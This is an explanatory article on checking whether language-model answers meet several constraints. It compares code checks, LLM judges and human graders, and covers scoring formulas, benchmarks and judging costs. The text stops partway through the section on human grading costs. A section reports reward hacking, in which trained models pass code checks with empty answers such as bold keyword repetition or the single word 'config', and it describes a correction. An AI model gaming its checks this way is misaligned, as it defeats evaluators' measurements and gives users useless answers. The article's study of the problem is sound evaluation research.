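# Language models as judges of open-ended answers: cost, reliability and coverage compared with human grading and programmatic checks

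## What has to be checked when an answer must meet several requirements?

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes answers to instructions. To find out how good a model is, evaluators give it many instructions and judge how well its answers carry them out. This is easy for some tasks, such as sums, where a program can compare the answer with the one correct number. Letters, summaries and advice are harder to judge because many different texts would be acceptable. Answers of this kind are called *open-ended responses*.

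Instructions often ask for several things, such as a length, a style and specific content. Each requirement is a *constraint*, and checking a response means deciding separately whether it meets each one. A program, a second language model or a person can make these decisions. The three differ greatly in price, in what they can check and in how often they are wrong.

### One instruction, five constraints

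Suppose a bicycle shop uses a language model to draft replies to customers. One customer rides four flat miles to work in all weathers and carries a laptop. The shop gives the model this leaflet:

> The Alder is a city bike with mudguards and a luggage rack. The Birch is a mountain bike with front suspension and no mudguards. The Cedar is a folding bike with small wheels. Each comes with a two-year warranty.

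The instruction is to recommend one of the three bicycles in a reply that

1. has at most 40 words,
2. contains the word "warranty",
3. has a friendly tone,
4. is faithful to the leaflet, and
5. recommends a bicycle that suits this customer.

Here are three responses that a model might produce.

- Response A: "Rain or shine, the Alder should serve you well! It has mudguards for wet days and a rack for your laptop bag, and it comes with a two-year warranty. Enjoy the ride!"
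- Response B: "What a good way to get to work! The Alder suits you nicely: it has mudguards, a rack for the laptop and a five-year warranty."
- Response C: "Buy the Birch. It is a mountain bike with front suspension. The warranty is two years."

A program can check the first two constraints almost instantly. It splits each reply at the spaces, compares the number of pieces (32, 25 and 16) with 40, then searches for the string "warranty". Code that decides by fixed rules like these is a *programmatic check*, and a constraint that code can decide is a *hard constraint*. Tone, faithfulness and suitability are *soft constraints*, which need interpretation. A word count or keyword search can't determine whether a reply is friendly, for example. All three responses pass both programmatic checks, so a shop that relied on code alone would send out the false promise in B and the bad advice in C.

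An *LLM judge* is a large language model (LLM) that grades another model's responses. The evaluator writes a prompt containing the instruction, the leaflet and the response, adds a question such as "Does the leaflet support every statement about the bicycle?", and asks for a yes or a no. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes this basic setup as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the response, C is the context that the evaluator supplies and ŷ is the judge's decision. The decision depends only on x and C, so a judge that isn't given the leaflet can only guess whether the warranty runs for two years or five. A judge can also compare two responses, or give reasons and advice along with its decision (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024, *LLMs-as-Judges*), but checking constraints mostly calls for a plain yes or no.

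A human grader can check all five constraints. A grader who cycles might also object that the folding Cedar could handle four flat miles, and that "suits" is a vague word for an instruction. But human grading is labour-intensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) treats human evaluation as the gold standard but calls it "exceptionally slow and costly".

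A *verdict* is one decision, by any checker, on whether one response meets one constraint. To find out how often a judge or a program errs, researchers compare its verdicts with human ones, called *gold labels*, which they treat as correct. For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, a 2026 paper, human annotators labelled 2,458 cases, each pairing a piece of work with one criterion. A *false pass* is a verdict that accepts a constraint the response did not meet, as when a judge accepts the five-year warranty in Response B. A *false fail* is the reverse error, as when a judge rejects Response A as unfaithful because the leaflet never mentions laptops. A program can also make both errors if its rule fits the requirement badly.

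Gold labels are a convention, and people disagree about hard cases. Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *InFoBench*, took the majority vote of three experts as theirs. For the bicycle replies, assume that the graders settled on these:

| Constraint | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 40 words | met | met | met |
| Contains "warranty" | met | met | met |
| Friendly tone | met | met | not met |
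| Faithful to the leaflet | met | not met | met |
| Suitable bicycle | met | met | not met |

### Why one grade is too little

The older practice is to give each response a single grade, say from 1 to 5. Response B might get a 4, and so might a reply that is right in every respect except that it runs to 41 words. Response B could cost the shop money, while the other reply's length is a minor fault. The person who has to improve the model cannot tell from a 4 what to fix.

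The remedy is a more detailed *rubric*, a term from educational assessment for the written criteria by which a person or a model grades a response. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the judgment. A holistic rubric asks for one overall grade, an analytic rubric for separate grades on several qualities, and an atomic rubric for a yes or no on each smallest requirement. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives a reason besides diagnosis for grading criteria separately. A grader who scores everything together lets the impression of one quality influence the scores for the others, so a reply can earn credit for accuracy because it is charming. Separate grades also let researchers measure which criteria a grader handles badly.

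InFoBench is the standard example of the atomic kind. It consists of 500 instructions that experts broke down into 2,250 yes/no questions. One instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten customers, five positive and five negative, each opening with "CUSTOMER" and a number, with a two-sentence summary at the end. That yields eight questions, among them whether every review is one sentence long and whether the summary captures the main points. The rule is strict. If a single review out of ten runs to a second sentence, the answer for that question is no. (Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *MCJudgeBench*, allow a third label, "partial", for such cases.)

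Qin and colleagues also tested whether the questions made graders agree more. Three experts graded responses from five models to 50 of the instructions, first with an overall score from 1 to 5 and then question by question. Their agreement on which of two responses was better was 0.284 with overall scores and 0.532 with the questions, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect. The gap is large, but the sample is small, and familiarity may account for some of the gap because the experts always did the questions second, on responses they had already read.

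When an instruction is broken into yes-or-no questions, simply counting the yeses gives a false warranty the same weight as going one word over a 40-word limit. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore let the evaluator weight the criteria, but someone has to choose the weights. The questions also cover only what their writer thought to include. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their questions follow the explicit instruction and leave out truthfulness and harmlessness unless the instruction mentions them.

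### Two scores from the same verdicts

Evaluators can add up the verdicts in two ways. The *constraint-level score* is the share of all constraints that the responses met, pooled over all responses. InFoBench's version has the name Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio, or DRFR:

$$\text{DRFR} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} r_{i,j}}{\sum_i m_i}$$

Here $m_i$ is the number of requirements in instruction $i$, and $r_{i,j}$ is 1 if the response met requirement $j$ and 0 if it did not. The *response-level score* is the share of responses that meet every one of their constraints. With $N$ responses it is

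$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{m_i} r_{i,j}$$

The product is 1 only when every factor is 1, so one failure sinks the whole response.

Response A meets all five constraints, B meets four and C meets three. The constraint-level score is 12 out of 15, or 80%. Only A meets every constraint, so the response-level score is 1 out of 3, or 33%. If all three failures had been in Response C, the constraint-level score would still be 80%, but the response-level score would be 67%. The response-level score is also much more sensitive to a checker's mistakes. If a judge wrongly passes B's five-year warranty and gets the other 14 verdicts right, the constraint-level score rises from 80% to 87%, while the response-level score rises from 33% to 67%.

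Both scores go by several names. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses constraint-level and task-level pass rates, and *MDP-GRPO* (2026) uses soft and hard success rates. The soft success rate differs slightly from DRFR because it averages the share of constraints met in each response, while DRFR pools the constraints across all responses. If one response meets its only constraint and another meets five of ten, pooling gives 6 out of 11, or 55%, and averaging gives 75%. The two methods agree when every instruction has the same number of constraints, as in the bicycle example. *Prosa* (2026), a test built from Brazilian users' chats, uses InFoBench's pooled ratio with an LLM judge that answers yes or no for every item.

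The share of constraints a model meets can be much higher than the share of its responses that meet all of them. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models prompts with one to twelve hard constraints and checked every constraint by code. At eight constraints, the models met about 41% of the constraints, but only 5.7% of responses met all eight. If every constraint had the same independent 41% chance of being met, the second figure would be below 0.1%. The actual figure is higher, probably because the average mixes strong and weak models, and the strong ones produce most of the responses that meet all eight. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15, met 79.8% of constraints over the whole test and met every constraint in 64.2% of responses.

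The two scores can rank models differently. In Vasileva's results, Gemini 3.1 Pro met slightly fewer constraints than Llama 3.1 405B (42.1% against 46.4%) but met every constraint in about three times as many responses (39.4% against 12.4%), because its failures were concentrated in fewer responses. The scoring method may explain some of this. About half the time, Gemini left out the tags meant to mark its answer, so the program scored the entire output, and stray text can break several length and structure rules at once.

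The response-level score is the relevant one for a shop that sends out replies without reading them first, because the customer receives the whole reply. The constraint-level score is more useful to the people improving the model.

### How the verdicts multiply

Fifteen verdicts are an afternoon's amusement. A real evaluation has many prompts and many models, and often several samples of each model's answer, because the answer varies from run to run. The evaluation in *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (2026), for instance, averages over three samples per prompt and on four of its benchmarks uses an LLM judge for each separate criterion. With 1,000 prompts, 5 constraints, 10 models and 3 samples, the number of verdicts is

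1,000 × 5 × 10 × 3 = 150,000.

If the prompts resemble the bicycle prompt, code can produce two in five verdicts, or 60,000. The other 90,000 need a reader. Assuming one minute per verdict, which is optimistic for long responses, this would take one person 1,500 hours, or most of a working year. A majority vote of three people would take 4,500 hours. Each additional model adds 9,000 verdicts for each reader.

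Published evaluations can require thousands or even hundreds of thousands of verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch needed 5,586 for a modest comparison: 931 criteria, three systems and two judges. The part of ComplexIF that covers matters such as tone and audience has 10,003 rubric items, of which programs decide 2,044 and LLM judges decide 7,959. Xu and colleagues ran 14 models and had three judges grade each response, for a total of about 334,000 judge verdicts. No research group is going to hire people to do that much grading, and Lee and colleagues say the expense of checking many constraints at scale encouraged the use of LLM judges. The pressure to use them is greatest where, as You and colleagues point out, evaluation has to run continuously while a model is still in training.

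Researchers wanted to avoid paying human graders long before chatbots existed. In 2002, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues complained in *BLEU* that human evaluations of machine translation could take months, and proposed scoring a translation by the word sequences it shares with human translations. Such word-overlap metrics work only when good answers resemble one another, which they do not in conversation. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016) found no strong correlation between the metrics and human judgement of dialogue. To evaluate chatbots, researchers instead asked people to choose the better of two answers. In a 2023 paper, Zheng and colleagues reported collecting around 30,000 such votes in a month through a public website, and tested GPT-4 as a substitute for the voters on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions. IFEval, also from 2023, returned to programmatic checks by using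 only instructions that code can verify. In January 2024, InFoBench used an LLM to judge each requirement separately, and *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (2024) combined rules with LLM judges. The latest judges are agents that look things up or run code before they decide.

None of these methods has displaced the earlier ones. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 95% used automatic metrics, with BLEU still among the most common. The share using LLM judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, overtaking human evaluation, which had fallen from 51% to 43%. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reports LLM judges in half of a hand-annotated set of papers on long-form text. Yang and colleagues found an explicit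 comparison of LLM judges with human evaluation in only 16% of the 2025 papers.

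## How much of an instruction can a program check?

A few lines of code can check the bicycle shop's first two constraints by counting the pieces between spaces and searching for the string "warranty". The search ignores capitals, so "Warranty" at the start of a sentence also counts. Both checks always give the same reply the same verdict, and anyone can read the code to see why a reply failed. Whoever writes the code must also settle small questions that the instruction left open. Splitting at spaces makes "two-year" one word, so Response A has 32 words. A program that also split at hyphens would count 33, which could change the verdict on a reply close to the limit.

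Friendliness is hard to check with a fixed rule because tone depends on what the words mean together. The shop's programmer could count a reply as friendly if it contains an exclamation mark. This rule agrees with the gold labels for all three sample replies, since A and B contain at least one and C contains none. But it would reject "Thank you for writing, and I hope the Alder makes your mornings easier", which is friendly, and accept "Read the leaflet before you write to us!", which is not. A list of friendly words doesn't help much either, because "enjoy" is warm in "Enjoy the ride" and sarcastic in "Enjoy getting soaked". The programmer could train a classifier on friendly and unfriendly examples, but that would be a statistical model with errors of its own, not a fixed rule.

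Code can sometimes check part of a soft constraint. A rule that the word before "year" must be "two" would catch the five-year warranty in Response B. It would miss a wrong promise that doesn't use the word "year", such as "we'll repair it free until your children leave home". Someone also has to foresee an error before they can write a rule against it.

### IFEval and IFBench

The best-known tests of hard constraints leave out tone. IFEval, from 2023, has about 540 prompts and 25 types of constraint, such as minimum lengths, required keywords, text all in capitals, a ban on commas, or output in the JSON data format. According to *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), 56.4% of the prompts contain one constraint, 33.1% contain two and 10.5% contain three.

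IFEval reports constraint-level and response-level scores, each in a strict and a loose version. Strict scoring checks the response exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring, as *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes it, also checks the response with the asterisks for bold or italic text removed, with the first line removed, with the last line removed, and with combinations of these changes. The constraint counts as met if any version passes. If a model puts "Here is a reply you could send:" above a 38-word reply to the cyclist, the 45-word output fails the strict check but passes the loose one. However, loose scoring also passes a response whose only forbidden comma is in the last line.

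By 2025 many models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only two billion parameters, and the test no longer separated good models from mediocre ones. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had trained their models on IFEval's 25 types of constraint. They built a successor, IFBench, with 58 new types in seven groups (count, ratio, words, sentence, format, custom and copy). They collected some from users, who described constraints they had tried, and wrote others by hand, keeping only those that a short Python function could check. They added at most two constraints to each request, taken from real chatbot conversations, and people checked that each combination made sense. IFBench has 300 of these prompts. Some of the constraints are useful, such as a range for the number of words, while others are more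 like puzzles, such as including ten palindromes or using only words whose length is a prime number.

Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues interpret the gap between the two tests as overfitting, with models learning IFEval's constraints but not how to follow constraints in general. That is plausible, but they also deliberately chose difficult constraints, and the gap doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

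Those scores date from mid-2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, but the benchmark is still in use. According to *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, assesses instruction following by IFBench's constraint scores alone. Strong models also still fail hard constraints when given many at once. GPT-5.5, the best model in Vasileva's 2026 test, missed about a fifth of them.

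### What share of constraints is hard?

Code can check roughly a quarter of the constraints in two collections that mix hard and soft ones. Lee and colleagues sorted the 653 constraints in MCJudgeBench, their test set for judges, into eight types by what a checker has to do, using 717 tags in all. Code can handle three of the types, which are lexicon (whether certain words appear), numeric (counts and limits) and format (JSON, tables, headings). These three account for 171 tags, or 24%. The other tags cover things such as required content, faithfulness, factual accuracy and style.

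There are more tags than constraints because 64 of the 653 constraints have two tags. For example, a request for a table comparing the three bicycles has a format that code can check and content that it can't. As few as 107 constraints (16%) would be only hard if all 64 included a hard type, compared with 171 (26%) if none did.

*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes a training set with a similar share of hard constraints, about 22%. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers chose the mix in both cases. Peng and colleagues had a language model write constraints that existing answers already met, and used a script to add the length limits. Lee and colleagues took their instructions from two older benchmarks and left out types of task that tend to need cultural or background knowledge, which may have removed more soft constraints than hard ones.

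Real requests are a better basis for an estimate, and *WildIFEval* (Lior, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gathered thousands of multi-constraint instructions from actual users. The hard share in everyday use probably differs from the benchmark figures, and is most likely lower. Pyatkin and colleagues, whose own benchmark consists entirely of hard constraints, acknowledge that many constraints in real use have no easily verifiable answer, and that theirs can seem contrived. *SEIF* (2026) notes that users may refer to outside documents and leave some requirements implicit. Implicit requirements, such as the bicycle shop's unwritten rule against insulting the customer, are usually soft and appear on nobody's list, so a share computed from lists overstates what code covers.

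A program may also be unable to check instructions about how to do a task. If a user tells a model to "read each file individually" before answering, the finished text doesn't show whether it did, as *The Compliance Gap* (2026) notes. A program could check this only with a log of the model's actions. On the other hand, a company whose software passes a model's output straight to another program may care mostly about format, so its hard share could be well above a quarter.

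The share of hard constraints matters even more for the response-level score. If each of an instruction's five constraints independently had a 24% chance of being hard, all five would be hard in fewer than one instruction in a thousand. Code can therefore almost never confirm that a response meets every constraint, though it can often show that a response fails, because one broken word limit is enough.

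### Code, a judge, or both

If code suits a quarter of the constraints and a language model can judge the rest, the work can be divided between them. Peng and colleagues tested this plan in 2025. Each item in their test consists of an instruction and two responses, and the checker has to pick the response that follows the instruction better. The test is called IFBench but is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name by Pyatkin and colleagues. The hard constraints concern length, format and keywords, and the soft ones concern style and content. The code-only method used automatically generated code for every constraint, even the soft ones. The judges were QwQ-32B, which reasons at length before it answers, and Qwen2.5-72B, which does not. The columns give accuracy on items where the worse response breaks only hard constraints, on items where it breaks only soft ones, and on the whole test.

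| Checker | Hard | Soft | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| QwQ-32B only | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B only | 19.7% | 45.3% | 28.6% |
| Code for hard, QwQ-32B for soft | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

Guessing between two responses would give 50%, so most of these figures look worse than chance. This is probably because ties count as errors, including when a checker passes both responses. If so, the 13.2% means that code could rarely distinguish a response in the right style from one in the wrong style. The judges did especially badly on keywords and length, which Peng and colleagues attribute to language models' difficulty with counting.

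The combination is the best of the four methods because it uses each checker where that checker is stronger. An accuracy of 48.1% doesn't support Peng and colleagues' further conclusion that advanced language models can verify soft constraints reliably, although both judges are old by now and newer ones should do better.

They then used the verdicts to train a model by reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, a checker scored them, and the training made answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The training set had about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. Code gave each answer a 1 if it met all its hard constraints and a 0 otherwise, QwQ-32B did the same for the soft constraints, and the reward was the average of the two scores. Peng and colleagues started from a small open model, TÜLU 3 SFT, and repeated the training with parts of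 the reward removed. They tested the resulting models on IFEval, on the third turn of the conversations in Multi-IF, and on CFBench, which covers a wide range of constraint types.

| Source of the reward | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Code for hard constraints only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| QwQ-32B for soft constraints only | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
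| QwQ-32B for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| Code for hard, QwQ-32B for soft | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |

Training with code checks alone raised the model's IFEval score by six points but lowered its CFBench score. About 78% of the constraints in the training set were soft, and code checks alone gave the model no reward for meeting them. When QwQ-32B judged every constraint instead, the trained model scored within three points of the one trained with both methods on all three tests, even though QwQ-32B counts poorly. Differences of a point or two may be noise, but leaving out the judge clearly lowered scores more than leaving out the code.

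### Rules that reject good answers

Even on hard constraints, code-only checking reached just 61% in that test. A rule can wrongly pass a reply or wrongly fail it. A search for "rack" passes a reply that mentions only a cycle track. False fails are common when a rule is stricter than the instruction's writer intended. If the shop searches for "warranty", a reply that says "all our warranties last two years" fails because it uses the plural.

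IFEval's loose scoring is meant to reduce false fails. Peng and colleagues found that 79.9% of GPT-4o's responses met every constraint under strict scoring and 84.8% did under loose scoring. This difference of about five points comes entirely from how the scoring treats introductory lines and asterisks, and it is larger than the gap between many neighbouring models on a ranking.

Some checks are faulty. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found a few broken test cases in IFEval. One prompt asks for at least four "#" characters, but the counting function accepted only the letters a to z. Another asks the model to repeat a sentence exactly, commas included, and also to avoid commas, so no response can satisfy both. Mistakes like these recur identically in every evaluation that uses the code, so every model loses the same points and the mistakes are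 easy to overlook when comparing models. For the same reason, one correction fixes every affected verdict.

### Answers that satisfy the rule and nothing else

A one-word reply to the cyclist, "warranty", passes both of the shop's programmatic checks. Models do produce answers like this. In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues measured how often good constraint scores go together with poor answers. They ran current leading models on IFBench and scored each response twice. IFBench's own code, with loose scoring, checked whether the response met its constraints. Three judge models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, rated how well it answered the underlying request on a scale from 1 to 10, and Yoon and colleagues averaged their ratings. They also had the models answer the same requests without any constraint, for comparison.

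All the models answered well without the constraints. Adding constraints lowered the quality of their answers, most of all for the models with the highest constraint scores. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in an explanation, and its whole answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The code gave this answer full credit, but the judges gave it 2.00, compared with 9.33 for the model's unconstrained answer.

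Some loss of quality is unavoidable. Nobody can write a good summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet, and the judges rated every answer against the request without its constraint. But including five numbers in an explanation is easy, so the DeepSeek answer's loss of quality was avoidable.

The problem gets worse when the result of the check becomes the reward in training. The model then learns to give whatever answers pass, including ones that defeat the purpose of the check, which is known as *reward hacking*. Pyatkin and colleagues saw this in 2025 with a prompt that posed a problem about flower prices and asked for certain keywords, highlighted sections and at least 972 words. A trained model answered by repeating the keywords over and over in bold type. Yoon and colleagues trained five small model configurations on 95,373 prompts, each with one to five hard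 constraints. When the check was the only reward, the average share of IFBench responses that met all their constraints rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but average quality, now rated by GPT-5.6 Sol alone, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Among responses that went from failing the check to passing it, quality fell by 2.05 points. One trained model was asked to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times, and it replied only "config".

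Their correction, which they call CALIF, starts from Bayes' rule. Let $x$ be the request, $c$ the constraints and $y$ the response. Then

$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(c \mid y, x)\; p(y \mid x).$$

The first factor on the right is high when the response meets the constraints, which is what the code checks. The second is high when the response is a likely answer to the request, which a reward from code alone does not measure. A copy of the model from before the training can estimate this second factor, because a language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of a text. The response's likelihood score $\ell$ is the average logarithm of these probabilities, with only the request as context. For example, "Config" scores very low as an answer to a request for an explanation.

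Simply rewarding a high $\ell$ doesn't work. When Yoon and colleagues tried it on their smallest model, the responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens (pieces of words) on average and became repetitive, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. Quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. CALIF instead sets a lower and an upper bound for each prompt. The old model writes one answer to the request with its constraints and one to the request alone. The likelihood scores of these two answers, both computed with only the request as context, are $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$. Normally $\ell_0$ is the lower, and with $v$ as the share of constraints that the response meets, the reward is

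$$r = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

and it is also 0 if the response meets no constraint. An answer that neglects the request can still earn credit for its constraints but gets no bonus, and a suspiciously predictable one gets nothing. Across the five configurations, CALIF raised the share of responses meeting their constraints to 34.6% and left quality at 4.59, slightly above the starting point. It also beat the untrained models in 40 of 45 comparisons on three benchmarks with wider rubrics, while training on the code's verdict alone did so in 14.

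LLM judges supplied the quality ratings, and they make mistakes too, but readers need no expertise to assess examples such as "config". CALIF changes only how a model learns, so IFBench still scores the models that give emptier answers higher, at 44.9% against 34.6%. An evaluator who relies on code can guard against this by adding a soft constraint that the response must answer the request, and paying for a human or LLM judge to check it.

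### Can a language model write the checks?

IFBench needed a function for each of its 58 constraint types. People write far more varied constraints than these, too many for a programmer to code each one. A language model can write the functions instead, if there is a way to check that they work. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, had DeepSeek v3.1 split each instruction into single constraints and write a function for each. A function had to run without crashing and score above 80% (at least five correct) on six test cases, which a language model also wrote. If a function failed, DeepSeek wrote a new one.

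Li and colleagues compared the results with IFEval's official code on 108 responses, of which 81 met all their constraints and 27 did not.

| Checker | False passes (of 27) | False fails (of 81) |
|---|---|---|
| One model-written function per constraint | 0 | 15 |
| One model-written function per instruction | 0 | 34 |
| LLM judge | 4 | 29 |

Writing a separate function for each constraint more than halved the false fails, though the rate was still 19% (15 of 81). The judge had to assess the whole instruction at once, which put it at a slight disadvantage in this comparison. The six test cases are a weak safeguard, because a model that misreads a constraint may write a wrong function and matching wrong tests. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) has a model revise its checks after seeing examples of their false passes and false fails. This can expose a misreading, but someone must first supply correct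 labels.

Model-written code makes checking cheaper. Peng and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B write the checks for length, format and keywords in their training set, and found almost no errors when they inspected the code by hand. It also extends coverage to hard constraints that occur in a single prompt, such as "mention each of our three shops exactly once", which were never worth a programmer's time to check.

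There is little evidence that generated code makes soft constraints checkable by a program. Li and colleagues limited their method to constraints that code can verify, and when Peng and colleagues used generated code on soft constraints, accuracy was 13.2%. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) describes a system that generates checks for some constraints and uses GPT-4.1 to judge the semantic ones. Of its 18 false fails, 12 came from GPT-4.1's verdicts on semantic constraints, and another 4 occurred when the system failed to generate a check and used an LLM judge instead.

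Another approach starts with a program and derives the instruction from it. *LogicIF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) took 426 programs from programming contests and had a model describe each one as step-by-step instructions in plain English. The model under test has to carry out the steps without seeing the program, and running the program gives the correct result. Every instruction made this way is checkable, however intricate its logic. But each has one right answer, so the method can't produce open-ended requests, such as one for a friendly letter to a cyclist.

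## What does a verdict cost, and what makes the bill grow?

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token. Anthropic's *Pricing* page puts a token at about 0.75 English words, so the 32 words of Response A come to about 43 tokens. The evaluator pays one price for input tokens (everything in the prompt) and a higher price for output tokens (everything the judge writes). The bill for an LLM judge is

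$$\text{cost} = n\,(t_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + t_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}})$$

where $n$ is the number of calls to the model, $t_{\text{in}}$ and $t_{\text{out}}$ are the average numbers of input and output tokens per call, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per token.

### Five constraints in one call or in five

OpenAI listed its mid-priced model GPT-6 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens in late September 2026, and Anthropic listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at the same prices in early October. Suppose the bicycle shop has one of these models check all five constraints. The prompt contains

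- 1,500 tokens of standing instructions on how to judge, the same for every reply,
- 200 tokens for the customer's message, the leaflet and the reply, and
- 20 tokens for each constraint.

For each constraint the judge writes a yes or no and a short explanation, which takes 60 tokens.

If one call covers all five constraints, the input is 1,500 + 200 + 5 × 20 = 1,800 tokens and the output is 300 tokens. The cost is $0.0036 + $0.0030 = $0.0066 per reply. With a separate call for each constraint, the judge processes the instructions and the reply five times, so the input grows to 5 × 1,720 = 8,600 tokens. The output stays at 300 tokens, and the cost rises to $0.0172 + $0.0030 = $0.0202 per reply, about three times as much.

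In general, for $m$ constraints, $s$ tokens of standing instructions and $r$ tokens for the case itself, separate calls add

$$(m-1)(s+r)\,p_{\text{in}}$$

to the cost of each response, provided the judge writes the same amount either way. A wordy rubric also adds to the input. *RubriX* (2026) points out that a judge reprocesses the whole rubric for every judgment, so the cost grows with the number of grade levels and the length of their descriptions.

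The imaginary evaluation with 1,000 prompts, ten models and three samples produces 30,000 replies. Without reasoning, judging them would cost $198 with one call per reply and $606 with one call per constraint. Most current models reason before they answer, and the provider charges for the reasoning as output. A realistic allowance is 400 reasoning tokens per constraint when one call covers all the constraints and 600 when each has its own call, about what Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash used in an experiment described below. The following table shows the total cost to the nearest ten dollars. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

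| | One call per reply | One call per constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Short explanations only | $200 | $610 |
| Add reasoning | $800 | $1,510 |
| Cache the standing instructions | $720 | $1,100 |
| Use batch processing | $360 | $550 |
| Run every call three times | $1,080 | $1,650 |

Having the judge reason quadruples the cost of the cheaper method. It also narrows the cost gap between the two methods, because the judge has to reason about each constraint in both.

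With *prompt caching*, the provider stores its processing of a prompt's opening and reuses it when a later prompt begins with the same text. For both models, reusing stored tokens costs $0.20 per million instead of $2. Storing them costs 25% more than ordinary input, which hardly matters when thousands of calls share the same instructions. Batch processing halves all prices for customers who can wait for their results, and Anthropic lets them combine it with caching. A common precaution against inconsistent verdicts is to run every call three times and take the majority verdict, which triples the bill.

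The choice of model affects the cost more than any of these factors. GPT-6 Luna costs a twentieth as much per token as GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-6 Astra costs five times as much as Sol. If all three wrote the same number of tokens, the job that costs $800 with Sol would cost $40 with Luna and $4,000 with Astra.

The bicycle replies are so short that reading them five times costs almost nothing. If each response were a 3,000-word report (4,000 tokens), reading all 30,000 reports once would add $240, and reading them five times would add $1,200. Caching can avoid most of the repeated cost, but only if the report comes before the constraint in the prompt. The provider then charges 1.25 times the ordinary price for the report on the first call and a tenth of that price on each of the other four, so five readings cost 1.65 times as much as one uncached reading, or about $400. If the constraint comes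 first, the five prompts diverge before the report begins, and the provider charges full price for the report every time.

### Joint and separate calls in practice

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured this difference using actual bills. In September 2026 they had three low-priced models judge 1,021 texts, including learners' essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. Each text had 4.9 criteria on average, so each model gave 5,003 verdicts.

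| Judge | Separate calls, per 1,000 verdicts | Cost of separate calls relative to joint calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.37 | 1.82 times |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.84 | 1.23 times |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $4.11 | 1.79 times |

Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests as joint calls but cost less than twice as much. Output made up more than half of every judge's bill, and a judge has to write about each criterion however the criteria are grouped. Joint calls did reduce reasoning, by half for Luna and by a third for the other two judges. The cost ratio for DeepSeek is less reliable because Rao and Callison-Burch used that model through OpenRouter, a reseller that spread the calls over many providers and billed more than DeepSeek's list price. At list prices, the ratio would have been 1.56.

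Luna's separate calls cost $1.84 in total with caching and would have cost $3.45 without it. But the prompts gave the criterion before the text, so the cache could serve little more than the standing instructions. In nearly every call, OpenAI charged slightly more than the full price for the text, because it billed the text at the higher rate for storing new material, even though no later call would use it.

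Joint calls were significantly more accurate than separate calls in two of 27 comparisons (three judges on nine sets of texts) and significantly less accurate in another two. The other 23 showed no significant difference. An evaluator can therefore reasonably start with the cheaper joint calls and check a sample with separate ones.

DeepSeek charged less per token than OpenAI did for Luna, at $0.15 against $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.60 against $1.20 per million output tokens. DeepSeek's verdicts still cost more than twice as much as Luna's, mainly because it wrote almost five times as many output tokens. A trial run on a hundred responses is therefore a better guide to a judge's cost than a price list alone. When Rao and Callison-Burch set reasoning effort to high, Luna's cost rose by about a quarter and Gemini's doubled.

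### What people and programs cost

For a person the unit of cost is time. With $n$ verdicts, $u$ minutes per verdict, an hourly wage $w$, a platform fee that adds a share $f$ to the wage, and training costs $T$, the bill is

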